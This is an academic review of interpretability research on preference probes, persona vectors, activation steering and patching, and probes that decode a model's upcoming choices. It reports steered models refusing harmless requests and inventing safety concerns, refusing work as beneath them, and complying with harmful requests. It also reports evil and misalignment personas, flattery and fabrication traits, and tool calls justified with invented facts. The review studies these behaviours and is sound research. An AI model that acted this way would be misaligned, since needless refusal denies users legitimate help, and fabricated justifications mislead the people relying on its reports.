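A simpler explanation than this push replacing Damien Kross with the Assistant is that it changes how attractive each task is to the current persona. A switch to the Assistant could explain a change from a harmful task to a helpful one, but steering had nearly the same effect when both tasks were harmless and when both were harmful, and it favoured whichever task received the push. To explain these results, a persona switch would have to bring in a different character for each pair and each order.

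Persona and valuation are less clearly separated when the model writes freely. Gilg and colleagues added the direction throughout open-ended conversations and had another model rate the replies for evilness. With the Assistant persona, the rating stayed near its minimum at every steering strength, but with the evil persona it rose from 3.14 to 4.9. In their example, the evil persona, Damien Kross, is asked what makes a meaningful life. Gemma refuses the role and praises empathy without steering, but when steered it answers as Kross and is enthusiastic about betrayal.

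The unsteered average of 3.14 could come from replies that are all moderately evil, or from a mixture of personas, with the Assistant refusing in some replies and Kross performing wholeheartedly in others. Sorting repeated replies to each prompt by speaker would show which explanation is right. If the replies fell into two groups, the preference direction would affect how often Kross replies as well as how attractive tasks are.

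### The choice before the first token

Steering acted on the task tokens, but the probe read the end-of-turn token that follows them. Gilg and colleagues used activation patching to connect the two. They ran Gemma on a pair of tasks in one order, copied the hidden states at the end-of-turn token, and pasted them into a run with the tasks in the opposite order. Suppose Gemma prefers the same task in both orders, so it picks the first slot in one run and the second in the other. If the pasted states carry the choice, they should change which task Gemma picks in the second run.

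Replacing the hidden state at every layer changed Gemma's choice in 56.9% of 9,611 runs. When one layer was patched at a time, patching had almost no effect up to layer 24, changed more than half the choices from layer 28 to 34, and had no effect at layer 35. Steering the task tokens had worked at layers 17 to 26, which are mostly earlier. This suggests that Gemma evaluates each task at that task's tokens, then gathers the result at the end-of-turn token, and then uses it to start the reply. Gilg and colleagues call this evidence tentative.

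In a smaller set of runs, they varied what the two prompts had in common:

| Second prompt | Choices that changed |
|---|---|
| Same tasks, opposite order | 84% |
| Same tasks, with labels 1 and 2 instead of A and B | 75% |
| Two unrelated tasks | 31% |

The 31% must come from information about position, roughly "pick the second slot", because the preferred task is no longer available. The remaining 53 percentage points depend on which task the model preferred.

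Both runs in these experiments used the default Assistant persona, yet the pasted state changed the choice. A state can therefore determine a choice through information about slots and tasks, and a probe that predicts the choice from that state might rely on this information. Pasting the end-of-turn state from a Damien Kross run into an Assistant run with the same tasks in the same order would show how much of the persona's effect on choice passes through this one token.

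The patching result also limits when a different persona could affect Gemma's choice. When the choice is nearly certain before Gemma generates the first token, the early sampled tokens are unlikely to bring in another persona that would choose differently.

### How far the result extends

Qwen is the clearest exception. At the layer where Gilg and colleagues steered it, the probe predicted utilities slightly better than on Gemma (r = 0.946 against 0.874), but steering changed the choice rate by only 0.06, compared with 0.94 on Gemma. Steering at the five other layers they tried didn't work either. Increasing the strength up to fortyfold produced changes between 0.05 and 0.17, with no trend. The pilot used only ten pairs, but an effect as large as Gemma's would have been obvious even with ten.

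They suggest that the architecture may be responsible, since other researchers have found that adding a single vector has weaker effects in mixture-of-experts models. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) offers another possible reason. A probe's weight vector can point well away from the difference between the average hidden states of two classes, and that difference may be what the model responds to. To a first approximation, the probe's steering effect relative to that of the mean difference is

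relative effect ≈ relative strength × cos(w, Δμ)

where w is the probe's weight vector, Δμ is the mean difference, and the relative strength is how much harder one can push along w before the side effects become equally large. In the cases studied, the cosine was between 0.25 and 0.46 and the relative strength between 1.3 and 1.5. This leaves a probe direction with roughly a third to two thirds of the effect. A handicap of that size would not explain a fifteenfold difference between Qwen and Gemma, where the researchers also steered with a probe direction. Steering Qwen with the average state for liked tasks minus the average for disliked ones would be a simple test.

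Probes also failed to transfer between personas on Qwen when the persona came from fine-tuning. After Gilg and colleagues fine-tuned the model to be a sadist, it chose the harmful task 78% of the time. A probe trained on the Assistant predicted the sadist's utilities at r = −0.10, and a probe trained on the sadist predicted the Assistant's at r = 0.05. On the persona it was trained on, the Assistant's probe reached r = 0.94 and the sadist's reached r = 0.71. The two personas seem to share almost none of the preference information that the probes use.

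Fine-tuning alone may not explain the sadist result. In Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on the ordinary model transferred to versions that other researchers had fine-tuned to have particular characters, such as a sarcastic or a poetic one. The probe beat the plain correlation between utilities for every character, including a malicious one, for which the probe scored 0.25 and the plain correlation was −0.14. Part of that success may come from reporting the best of five layers for each character. The sadist differed from the Gemma personas in model, size and type of training, so the experiment cannot show which of these caused the different result.

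Gilg and colleagues have narrowed their claim about how much the personas share. In the abstract on the website of ICML, a machine-learning conference, they describe the preference representation as "largely shared across personas". In the revised abstract, they write that "some preference information transfers across the prompted personas we test". The 6% for the evil persona and the strong bias towards the training persona fit the revised wording much better.

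The direction is one of several that predict task utilities. When Gilg and colleagues removed it from Gemma's states and trained a new probe on what remained, the new probe predicted utilities for held-out tasks almost as well, and they could repeat this several times. The later directions failed on unseen topics, so the first captures something more general. But the second direction tracked the preferences of different personas about as well as the first, with a median correlation of 0.55 compared with 0.58 for the first.

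Removing the preference direction while Gemma was choosing changed only 1 to 2% of its usual choices, but removing a random direction changed 4 to 25%. So the preference direction can influence a choice, but Gemma doesn't need it to choose. Gilg and colleagues think the computation is probably spread over many directions, and that deleting one direction out of 5,376 may be too small a change to reveal much.

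Another objection is that the direction measures compliance. A higher score might mean only that the model is following its persona prompt more closely, so steering would make an evil persona more evil without any valuation of tasks. Gilg and colleagues answer that steering made Damien Kross choose helpful tasks, against his prompt. They also moved the persona prompt to an earlier message, away from the tasks, and steering still shifted the choice rate from 0.10 to 0.90. The original probe's training data contained no persona prompts.

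Gilg and colleagues' strongest evidence that the direction doesn't just represent compliance comes from steering the Assistant. A strong negative push made it refuse harmless requests and invent safety concerns, while a strong positive push made it turn down work as beneath it. It failed to comply in both cases, but expressed opposite attitudes. However, a positive push of the same strength raised compliance with harmful requests from 0 to 65%, so the direction is clearly connected to willingness to obey. Gilg and colleagues do not claim to have ruled out every explanation based on instruction-following, or the possibility that steering simply makes a task more prominent in the prompt.

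### How a persona could act through valuation

If the preference direction measures valuation, even imperfectly, a persona may influence a choice indirectly. The prompt evokes a persona, the persona changes how the model values each task, and the values set the probability of each choice. For persona c, the last step is

P(A | c) = Φ( μ_A(c) − μ_B(c) )

The persona affects the choice only through the gap between the two values, so someone who knew the gap exactly could not predict the choice any better by also knowing the persona. The best predictor of the choice could therefore fail to identify the persona, even though the persona caused the choice.

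A high score for a programming task fits either the mathematician or the strategist, because programming problems are among the three favourite tasks of both. The mathematician's prompt stresses problems with definite answers, while the strategist's describes an interest in code only as a means of outwitting people or gaining leverage. By contrast, a persona direction, such as the altruism vector that Sun and Zhang steer in games, may identify a character correctly but still predict its choice between two programming problems badly.

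Valuations can also influence choices without any sign in the text. In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026), researchers used steering to attach a positive or negative pattern of activation to one of two meaningless "zones", then switched the steering off and let the model choose between them. The choice shifted in proportion to the strength of the earlier steering, even when every visible token was the same. The effect was almost absent in a base model and emerged during direct preference optimisation, a form of post-training that uses pairs of better and worse replies. A text baseline would miss such a valuation. A probe might find it, but the valuation need not belong to any particular persona.

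If the prompt leaves the persona uncertain, a model could produce a split by averaging either the personas' choices or their valuations. Suppose one persona has a weight of 0.75 and picks A 99% of the time, and another has a weight of 0.25 and picks A 1% of the time. A model that averages their choices picks A with probability 0.75 × 0.99 + 0.25 × 0.01, or about 0.75. If the model averages their valuations first, the probability is about 0.88, because the personas' valuation gaps between A and the alternative are +2.33 and −2.33, their weighted average is 1.16, and Φ(1.16) is 0.88. The replies then reflect a noisy compromise between two sets of preferences rather than a mixture of personas. Gilg and colleagues assigned one persona at a time, so their results do not favour either account. Prompts that evoke two personas with known preferences could separate the accounts, provided that something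 other than the choice itself fixed the persona weights.

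## What steering along a persona direction shows about choices

Gilg and colleagues built their preference direction from a model's choices. Persona directions come from contrasts between characters, so if steering along one changes what a model chooses, the choice can depend on something that distinguishes those characters. Anthropic's *Persona vectors*, a summary of research on these directions, describes each one as a pattern of activity that "controls that trait". For split choices, that could mean either of two things:

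1. Moving the hidden states along the direction changes how often the model picks A.
2. The hidden states of ordinary replies to one prompt differ along the direction, and these differences explain why some replies pick A and others pick B.

Steering tests the first claim. It cannot establish the second, because the experimenter supplies the movement along the direction.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar distinction using refusals. A probe can show that a hidden state predicts refusal, and an intervention can show that changing the state changes how often the model refuses under the conditions tested. Neither is enough to tell us what would have happened in a particular case if the state had been different, which is what we want to know about a single reply that picked B.

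### A direction that steers choices but does not split them

Suppose a model receives $100 and can either share it with a stranger or keep it. It writes a few sentences of reasoning before it chooses, and it shares in half of its replies to the prompt. At the end of the reasoning, the log-odds of sharing are

L = 2s + u

where s is the hidden state's position along an altruism direction and u covers everything else. Across the replies, s hardly varies and has a standard deviation of 0.05. The standard deviation of u is 1.5, mostly because the reasoning sometimes mentions that the two players will never meet again. If s and u vary independently, then

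Var(L) = 2² × 0.05² + 1.5² = 0.01 + 2.25

and the altruism direction accounts for less than half a percent of the variance.

An experimenter now adds 1 to s. The log-odds rise by 2, so a reply that was evenly balanced shares 88% of the time. Subtracting 1 lowers this to 12%. The direction clearly has a causal influence, but the push was 20 times the natural standard deviation of s, and a remark about never meeting again accounts for most of the difference between replies that share and those that don't.

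Steering estimates the factor of 2. To calculate how much of the split the direction explains, a researcher also needs the variance of s among unsteered replies to the same prompt. For a one-token answer, that variance is zero apart from rounding, so a persona direction could completely control the choice and still explain none of the differences between samples.

### Generosity and forgiveness in games

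Sun and Zhang steered Qwen 2.5-7B with their altruism vector while it played six games against an anonymous opponent. In the dictator game, the model decides how much of $100 to give a player who has no say. In the ultimatum game, the other player can reject the offer and leave both with nothing. In the trust game, any money the model sends triples, and the other player decides how much to return. The remaining games were a prisoner's dilemma, a game about overfishing a shared lake, and one in which the model has cost the other player $100 and can make amends.

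Without steering, the model gave $15 on average in the dictator game. When Sun and Zhang added three times the altruism vector (β = 3), it gave as much as $55. Its reasoning changed too. The word "kind" appeared 1.1 times per reply at β = 3, up from 0.02 without steering, and "utility" appeared 1.5 times per reply at β = −3, up from 0.2.

These averages could come from a mixture of very different replies, as could the evilness ratings in Gilg and colleagues' experiments. If 30% of replies gave $50 and the rest gave nothing, the average would also be $15, and steering could have raised it by making the $50 replies more common. That would look more like a change in persona weights than like one persona becoming more generous.

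The dictator game is the clearest test of altruism because the other player makes no decision. In the ultimatum game, a selfish player may offer more to avoid rejection, and in the trust game it may send more if it expects a good return. Sun and Zhang therefore built separate vectors for expectations of others, using instructions to assume that people are generous or selfish, or that they forgive or hold grudges. They rewrote the games so that the model had to predict what the other player would do. The expectation vectors changed these predictions more than the vectors for the model's own conduct did, and more often in the intended direction.

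The model therefore seems to represent how it behaves partly separately from how it expects others to behave. Two personas could be equally altruistic but trust strangers to different degrees, so a probe for altruism alone might miss why they choose differently in the trust game.

In every game, positive steering along the forgiveness direction raised the forgiveness ratings that another model, GPT-4.1-mini, gave the replies. But the steered model's choices became less forgiving in the trust game, in a game where it could pay to punish the other player, and in one where it chose a partner. In the trust game, where the other player had previously kept all the money, the strongly steered model wrote about rebuilding confidence and sent small sums, around $30. Without steering, it more often sympathised with the other player's difficulties and considered what it might gain by investing.

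A forgiving person may still want to rebuild trust slowly, so a cautious $30 is not necessarily insincere. But it means that a vector can change how a character talks without changing its choices in the way the vector's name suggests. The ratings are also not fully independent, because GPT-4.1-mini helped select the replies from which Sun and Zhang built the vectors. The amounts of money are better evidence about choices.

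### Steering away from a trait

Negative steering had weaker effects. Down to β = −2, subtracting the altruism vector made the model slightly more selfish. Beyond that, the model offered more money in the dictator and ultimatum games, the opposite of what we would expect if the vector were a simple scale of altruism. Sun and Zhang suggest that altruism and selfishness may lie along different directions. This fits their earlier finding that the model's altruism score was about the same whether it was told to be selfish or given no instruction. That finding would also fit if the model were already selfish by default, with little altruism to remove. Replies became less coherent under strong steering in either direction, so disruption may account for some of the reversal.

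A different way of steering can make suppression work better. Adding a fixed vector moves every state by the same amount, however much of the trait it contains. *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation* (2026) instead scales the part of the state that carries the persona:

h′ = h + (β − 1)·h_persona

At β = 0, this method removes the persona component without pushing the state past zero. In Llama 3 8B, it significantly suppressed five of six personas and worked in both directions for three of them. The methods that added a fixed vector had a significant effect in at most one direction for each persona.

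The thought experiment assumed that the log-odds change linearly with s. If pushes of +3 and −3 can both increase the gift, that assumption is wrong over that range, and we can infer little from the effect of a large push about the effect of a small natural difference between ordinary replies.

### The size of the push

The altruism vector is the average difference between altruistic and non-altruistic replies, which the model gave under opposite instructions. Setting β = 1 adds that full difference, and the largest gifts came at β = 3. Ordinary replies to a single prompt probably differ by much less, though Sun and Zhang did not measure this.

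In other experiments, steering had very little effect when its size was similar to the differences found between models. *Social Priors* measured the gap along emotion-related directions between models trained on prosocial and antisocial descriptions of AI users. Steering by up to four times that gap changed the amount of money a model transferred in a game by at most $0.13. Stronger steering had more effect.

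Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, found a larger mismatch when steering Qwen to put verbs into the past tense and Llama to translate English into Spanish. They compared prompts whose examples showed the task correctly with prompts in which they had shuffled the examples' answers. Adding a steering vector could restore the right answer after a shuffled prompt, but the vector was 77 times as large as the natural difference between the two prompts' hidden states in Qwen and 26 times as large in Llama. When they shrank the vectors to the natural size, the effect fell to less than 2% of what they got by copying the correct prompt's states into the steered layer and all later ones.

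These are extreme cases, since the researchers chose one task and one layer per model for a strong steering effect, and neither task involves a persona. Sun and Zhang's push was far closer to a natural difference. A large push can move a hidden state outside its usual range and activate a pathway that stays inactive in ordinary runs. That pathway may still produce the behaviour the researcher expected, a risk that Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) analyse in detail in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*.

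Removing a direction gives better evidence that a model ordinarily uses it. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* removed the misalignment-persona direction from the hidden states of a Qwen2.5 model fine-tuned on bad medical advice. The rate of general misalignment fell from about 21% to about 10%, while removing a random direction left it near 22%. So the direction contributes to how often the model misbehaves, but it may not explain which replies misbehave, because removal eliminates both the persona's average level and its variation between replies. Removing the persona could still halve the rate if every reply contained the same amount of it.

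### Fifty-three traits in two models

Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, tried persona vectors on a much wider range of behaviour. They chose 53 traits from four areas: therapy, primary teaching, work as an AI agent, and general personality and style. For each trait, they built a vector by contrasting replies to opposite instructions, then steered Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b at strengths from 0 to 2.5. A judge model rated each reply from 0 to 100 for the trait. They sorted the traits by the average rating without steering and the average gain at full strength:

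- **Natural:** a rating of at least 70 without steering and a gain of at most 10.
- **Steerable:** a rating below 70 without steering and a gain of at least 10, with ratings trending upwards at one or more layers.
- **Intractable:** a rating below 70 without steering and a gain of at most 10, or no usable contrast from which to build a vector.

| Area (number of traits) | Qwen3-8B: steerable / natural / intractable | gpt-oss-20b: steerable / natural / intractable |
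|---|---|---|
| Therapy (17) | 10 / 6 / 1 | 10 / 6 / 1 |
| General (19) | 16 / 3 / 0 | 7 / 7 / 4, plus "evil" |
| Primary teaching (8) | 2 / 6 / 0 | 1 / 7 / 0 |
| AI agent (9) | 0 / 9 / 0 | 0 / 9 / 0 |
| Total (53) | 28 / 24 / 1 | 18 / 29 / 5, plus "evil" |

Exaggeration, flattery and making things up were among the easiest traits to increase. Traits such as ethical or goal-oriented behaviour were already strong in both models. The three trait categories are coarse. Optimism in gpt-oss-20b started at 76 and gained 10.3, which fits none of their definitions, but Zeng and colleagues treated it as steerable. Changing the gain threshold from 10 to 5 or 15 changed the category of as many as 10 traits per model.

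Steering a natural trait upwards can show little about what its direction does, because a trait that starts at 95 can gain only 5 points, however strongly the direction affects the model. Steering it downwards would be more informative, but Zeng and colleagues did not systematically test negative strengths. They also did not compare the results with random vectors of the same size, and they limit their claims to behaviour. Another weakness is that gpt-oss-20b was both a test subject and the judge, although its ratings followed the same pattern as GPT-4.1-mini's on three traits in a third model.

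A steerable trait might not contribute to a model's ordinary choices. If a model almost never exaggerates until someone adds an exaggeration vector, exaggeration probably doesn't explain why its unsteered replies differ. A trait whose strength varies among replies to the same prompt would be a better candidate, but the average ratings do not show which traits vary this way.

Replies can still differ when the steering is the same, as the "evil" trait shows. Gpt-oss-20b refused to write evil examples, so Zeng and colleagues took the vector from a version that someone else had fine-tuned to be amoral. When they added it to the original model, the average evilness rating peaked at 61.6 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 44.4. The largest standard deviation possible with that average is 48.6, so most ratings must have been near 0 or 100.

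Every reply received the same vector, so the vector's size cannot explain why some replies were evil and others were not. Differences between the questions may explain much of the variation. Zeng and colleagues also found cases where the model's written reasoning started towards harmful content and then turned back to its safety policy. Repeating one question many times could show how often this turn depends on sampling.

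They also added two vectors at once, for all 171 pairs of general traits in Qwen3-8B. Both traits stayed strong in 64 pairs, and one trait dominated in 67. In the other 40, both traits fell by more than 20 points from their levels when steered alone. Both traits were steerable in all 40 of these pairs, and some pairs seem compatible, such as angry and evil. Two vectors at full strength may push the hidden state too far for either to work properly. Adding persona directions therefore does not reliably blend the personas, let alone make some replies express one persona and some the other.

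### Where a persona prompt enters the computation

Patching can trace how a persona in the prompt affects a model's answer, without the arbitrary choice of strength that steering requires. In *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, Poonia and Jain (2025) gave small models about 14,000 multiple-choice questions under system prompts such as "You are a good student" and "You are a bad student". For questions that a model answered correctly under one persona and incorrectly under the other, they copied the outputs of individual parts of the network from the correct run into the incorrect one.

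Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. In Llama 3.2 1B, copying the outputs of the MLPs in layers 1 to 3 or of the attention parts in layers 9 to 11 did the most to restore the correct answer. Copying the first MLP's output at the persona word alone worked nearly as well as copying it at every token. Poonia and Jain conclude that the early MLPs build a richer representation of the persona, which attention in the middle layers then uses to influence the answer.

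The result for the first MLP is less surprising than it sounds, because the two prompts differ only in the persona word, and copying the first MLP's output at that word is almost the same as restoring the original word. The attention result is more informative about when the persona begins to affect the rest of the prompt. In larger models, *Steering at the Source* (2026) found that the persona vector for "evil" changes sharply at one attention layer (layer 20 in Qwen and layer 14 in Llama) and then keeps nearly the same direction.

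The personas had small effects on the answers. Llama 3.2 1B answered 272 questions correctly as the "good student" but incorrectly as the "bad student", and did the reverse on 245. Two answers may have been almost tied on many of these questions, so any small change could have switched the model's choice. Poonia and Jain also exchanged activations between prompts with different personas. Their results show how an instruction can influence the probabilities before the reply, but a hundred replies to "You are a good student" would all start with the same persona information.

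### Whether a direction keeps its meaning

Comparing replies along a persona direction assumes that the direction means the same thing in all of them. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) give reasons to doubt this in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They trained a linear classifier on Gemma 3 27B's hidden states to separate true answers to yes-or-no questions from false ones. The training examples included a prompt declaring "opposite day", when the model should give wrong answers, so that the classifier would not just learn which answer the model was about to endorse.

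They then placed a conversation before the questions. In one version, the AI character talks about the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. After this conversation, the classifier still separated true from false answers to basic science questions, but it reversed the two for questions about chakras. The model's own accuracy on the chakra questions fell from 77.8% to 0%, while its accuracy on general facts fell only from 99% to 95%. A conversation about machine consciousness had a similar effect on questions about consciousness.

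The reversals seem to follow the role the model is playing. When Lampinen and colleagues had two AI characters argue about whether they were conscious, the classifier's scores rose and fell as the speaker changed. Clearly fictional stories had much less effect. Replaying a conversation that another model had written worked about as well as a live one, so the text alone was enough to shift the scores. The changes were weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and almost absent in the 4-billion-parameter version.

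The effect of steering could also reverse. Lampinen and colleagues used a direction that predicts, from the hidden state just before the answer, whether the model will say yes. Adding it made "yes" more likely for the chakra questions when there was no earlier conversation, but made "no" more likely after the chakra conversation. It worked as expected after the consciousness conversation, so the reversal does not happen in every role.

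These directions concern truth and yes-or-no answers, and nobody has shown that altruism or evil directions reverse in the same way. But a persona mixture is a likely place for such a reversal. If early tokens lead some replies into one role and others into another, the same score could affect the choice differently in the two groups. Researchers could check by steering slightly along the direction in several replies from each group and seeing whether the choice shifts the same way in both.

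### Exchanging the persona component between replies

Stronger evidence would come from replies to a single prompt that chose differently without any steering. Suppose one reply goes on to pick A and another goes on to pick B. After their texts have diverged, but before either states its choice, a researcher replaces the persona component of the first reply's hidden state with the second's:

h′_A = h_A + [ (h_B − h_A)·v̂ ] v̂

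Here h_A and h_B are the two hidden states, and v̂ is the persona direction scaled to length 1. The size of the change depends on the replies, and it is zero if they do not differ along v̂.

We can express the result as a share of the difference between the replies. Let q be the probability that the model will pick A from that point. If q is 0.9 in the first reply and 0.1 in the second, and exchanging the persona component lowers the first to 0.82, that component accounts for a tenth of the gap. A large steering vector might lower the same probability to 0.05, below its value in the second reply. Estimating q takes many continuations from the same point, because the choice in a single continuation could change by chance.

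*Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) copies hidden states between a correct and a false answer to the same prompt. As a control, it also copies states between two different false answers to check whether any change of state would alter the outcome. Because it replaces the whole state, a persona study would also have to exchange the persona component alone, everything except that component, and random directions.

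Exchanging part of one hidden state for the same part of another can still create an unnatural state. Grant and colleagues illustrate this with a circle of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on its edge, but combining the first coordinate of one with the second of the other gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) notes that researchers disagree about how often such exchanges succeed through pathways that are normally inactive. It would help to check that the altered state resembles those in other replies, and that the model answers unrelated questions as the second persona would.

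A failed exchange would also be hard to interpret, because the first reply's text remains in the context and later layers can recover the original persona from its earlier tokens. In Shih and colleagues' experiments, copying the natural state at one layer had almost no effect, while copying it at that layer and every later one produced the right answer on all 64 prompts for each model. Researchers would therefore need to try the exchange across several layers and tokens before ruling out a persona.

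## Telling a persona state from a state that encodes the coming answer

Suppose a probe reads hidden states partway through a model's replies and accurately predicts which ones will pick A. It could be reading any of three things:

1. A persona, which should also affect many unrelated choices.
2. A decision about this question, which need not affect any other choice.
3. The word the model is about to write, which may not match its eventual choice.

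Suppose a user asks a model whether it would rather write a limerick (A) or sort receipts (B), and the model has so far replied "The limerick sounds like more fun, so I'll pick". The next token will be "A". The hidden state at "pick" might represent a playful character, who would choose the limerick. It might represent a decision to write the limerick, which the model could have reached in any character. It also has to contain whatever the network needs to produce "A". A probe that read any one of these would predict A.

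Their predictions differ in other situations:

| What the probe reads | Just before "A" in this reply | Just before "B" in "B would be dull, so I'll pick A" | When the model later names a cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playful persona | A | A | A silly name |
| Decision on this question | A | A | No prediction |
| Next word | A | B | No prediction |

One hidden state can contain a persona, a decision and the coming word, since a persona can lead to a decision and a decision to a word. But the decision can differ between runs even when the persona is the same. In the patching experiment of Gilg and colleagues, copying one token's state from one run into another transferred the choice, and the model was the default Assistant in both runs.

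### Decisions to use a tool

Many language models can call tools, outside programs such as a search engine or a calendar. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) asked whether reasoning models decide whether to call a tool before they start to reason. They trained linear probes on Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, with prompts from two benchmarks, When2Call and BFCL. Just before the reasoning began, the probes predicted whether the model would call a tool with an AUROC above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 in three. These early predictions matched those of probes at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time.

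The probe is unlikely to be detecting the next word, because the model reasons first whether or not it then calls a tool. However, the right action differs between prompts. *When2Call* (2025) distinguishes four responses: answering directly, calling a tool, asking a follow-up question and admitting that the model can't answer. If the user wants a song and the only tool sets the volume, the model has no useful tool to call. A probe could therefore do well by detecting whether the tools fit the request. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) likewise found that a linear probe can detect a property of the task, whether it needs a tool, before the model replies.

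Esakkiraja and colleagues also drew their BFCL prompts from two collections, one in which a tool solves the request and one in which no tool fits, so a probe might partly be detecting which collection a prompt came from. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) describes the same problem in studies that take each type of reasoning from a different benchmark. Even if the probes do read a decision, a single persona that always tries to do the right thing would produce these results. The results concern differences between prompts and are not evidence of a persona.

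About 5% of the way into the reasoning, the AUROC dropped, then climbed back to nearly 1 by the end. The more likely explanation for the drop is that a linear probe on a single token can no longer find the information, though the model can still retrieve it from earlier tokens. Esakkiraja and colleagues suggest instead that thinking introduces uncertainty, but the text so far cannot, on average, become a worse guide to the final choice as it grows, because Var(q) never falls.

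To test for a causal effect, they steered towards and away from tool calls with a difference-of-means vector from the states before the reasoning, both while the model read the prompt and while it wrote its reply. At the strongest settings, steering changed the action in these shares of 100 held-out examples:

| Model and benchmark | Tool calls prevented | Tool calls induced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
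| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

In one example, a user writes "play baby Shark" and the only available tool sets the volume. Qwen normally explains that it can't play the song, but when steered it sets the volume to 100. Two judge models agreed on how to classify 58 of the calls that steering induced in Qwen on When2Call, and in 53 of these Qwen's written reasoning justified the call with invented facts, settings or user wishes.

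As a control, Esakkiraja and colleagues steered the model with a direction that separates true from false statements, taken from an unrelated task. This flipped none of the decisions, so a push of similar size in another direction is not enough to change them. To test whether the tool-call direction belongs to a persona, researchers would need to do the reverse and add it while the model makes choices unrelated to tools. If the direction represents an eager character, for example, adding it should also make the model volunteer for extra work.

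The steering also continued after the model finished reasoning and began its answer, so it might have directly promoted the token that opens a tool call. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) found a feature late in the network that responds to an internal state for calling and promotes that opening token. Setting this feature alone to its value from a run with a tool call led to calls in 37% of 200 test cases, compared with 6.5% for a control feature. The decision to call a tool may be hard to separate from the opening token this late in the network.

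### Answers before written reasoning

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, studied ordinary questions with two possible answers. They gave five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters a prompt ending in "Let's think step by step:" and read the hidden state at the colon. They randomised which answer was A and which was B and sorted the examples by meaning, so that the probe could not succeed by predicting a letter. Its AUROC for the final answer depended heavily on the task:

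| Task | Range over the five models |
|---|---|
| Does a sentence contain an anachronism? | 0.988–1.000 |
| Is an action socially acceptable? | 0.993–0.998 |
| Is a sentence about sport plausible? | 0.808–0.961 |
| Does a conclusion follow from the premises? | 0.688–0.878 |

The probes were weakest on logic, where reasoning helped the models most. Gemma 2 9B, for example, got 65.4% of the logic questions right without reasoning and 89.6% with it. If the model works out its answer as it writes, the state at the colon cannot fully contain the answer.

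A model can still change an early answer as it reasons. When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, at most 20% of answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, so the models usually did not need their own reasoning to reach an answer. But when they replaced it with misleading reasoning, between 52 and 78% of the answers about anachronisms changed.

Steering along the probe's direction flipped answers more often than steering along random directions at right angles to it. The comparison matters because a strong random push can reduce a model to guessing, which flips about half of its answers to two-choice questions. In one case the steered model justified its new answer by claiming that Lionel Messi plays basketball. Cox and colleagues acknowledge that they steered at every token after the prompt, including those that state the answer, so part of the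 effect may come from steering the answer tokens directly. In GPT-OSS 20B, a reasoning model, steering had hardly any effect beyond the random baseline, even on anachronisms, where the probe's AUROC exceeded 0.9.

They think the probes detect concepts relevant to the task, such as "impossible" or "implausible", rather than a state that means "my answer is yes". A sentence about an iPhone at Iwo Jima should activate such a concept whichever character is answering. The probes might instead detect an agreeable persona that tends to say yes, which can be tested by comparing two tasks. On the anachronism task, "yes" means that something is wrong with the sentence, but on the sports task it means that the sentence is plausible. A probe trained on anachronisms should therefore predict "yes" answers about sport if it detects an agreeable persona, and "no" answers if it detects implausibility.

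### A decision that forms late

Models do not always have an answer ready before they reason. In *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026), Qwen3-8B follows a conversation among several people and decides whether to speak or stay silent. This decision is a plausible place to look for a persona, since a talkative character and a reserved one would often choose differently.

Before the reasoning, a probe predicted the decision with an AUROC of 0.664, barely above the 0.631 of a text baseline. The AUROC stayed between 0.64 and 0.68 until three quarters of the way through the reasoning, then reached 0.976 at the end. The state before the reasoning contained more information about the situation than about the decision. From that state, a probe identified which of five kinds of help the conversation called for, such as a factual correction or a definition, with a balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over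 the categories) of 0.506, compared with about 0.29 for probes trained on shuffled labels. By the end of the reasoning, the accuracy with real labels had fallen to 0.335.

Mendi and Bent also fine-tuned the model to output its decision immediately, as a single symbol. The probe's AUROC at the end of the prompt was then 0.997. But the next token was the decision, so the probe could have been detecting either the decision or the symbol the model was about to output. The AUROC of 0.976 at the end of the reasoning is ambiguous for a similar reason, and there the probe may also have been detecting what the model had just written.

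The decision probably does not always come late, even in this model. The main result comes from 196 examples with short, reconstructed conversations. With full conversations, the state before the reasoning contained a little more information than the text baseline could explain. A probe trained on the short versions did little better than chance on the full ones, so it had not found a general "speak up" state. Mendi and Bent also found that mixing examples from different sources inflated the early scores. This strengthens the suspicion that the tool-call scores of 0.90 and above come partly from how the prompts were put together.

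### The word about to be written

Reasoning often names several options before settling on one, so researchers can test separately whether a hidden state predicts the next word or the final decision. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, used logic puzzles with several candidate answers. They read the hidden state at the token just before the first mention of a wrong candidate, when the right answer had not yet appeared in the reasoning. In a reply that considers "Kite", rejects it and concludes with "Moss", this is the token before the first "Kite". At these positions, they trained one probe to predict the candidate about to appear and another to predict the final answer.

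In Qwen3.5-4B, over 353 replies, the first probe was right 96.6% of the time and the second only 22.1%. Guessing at random among the candidates would get the final answer right 18.6% of the time. The baseline for the next candidate is higher, at 23.4%, because a probe could rule out the right answer and guess among the rest. Han and colleagues measure the difference after subtracting each baseline:

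(0.966 − 0.234) − (0.221 − 0.186) ≈ 0.70

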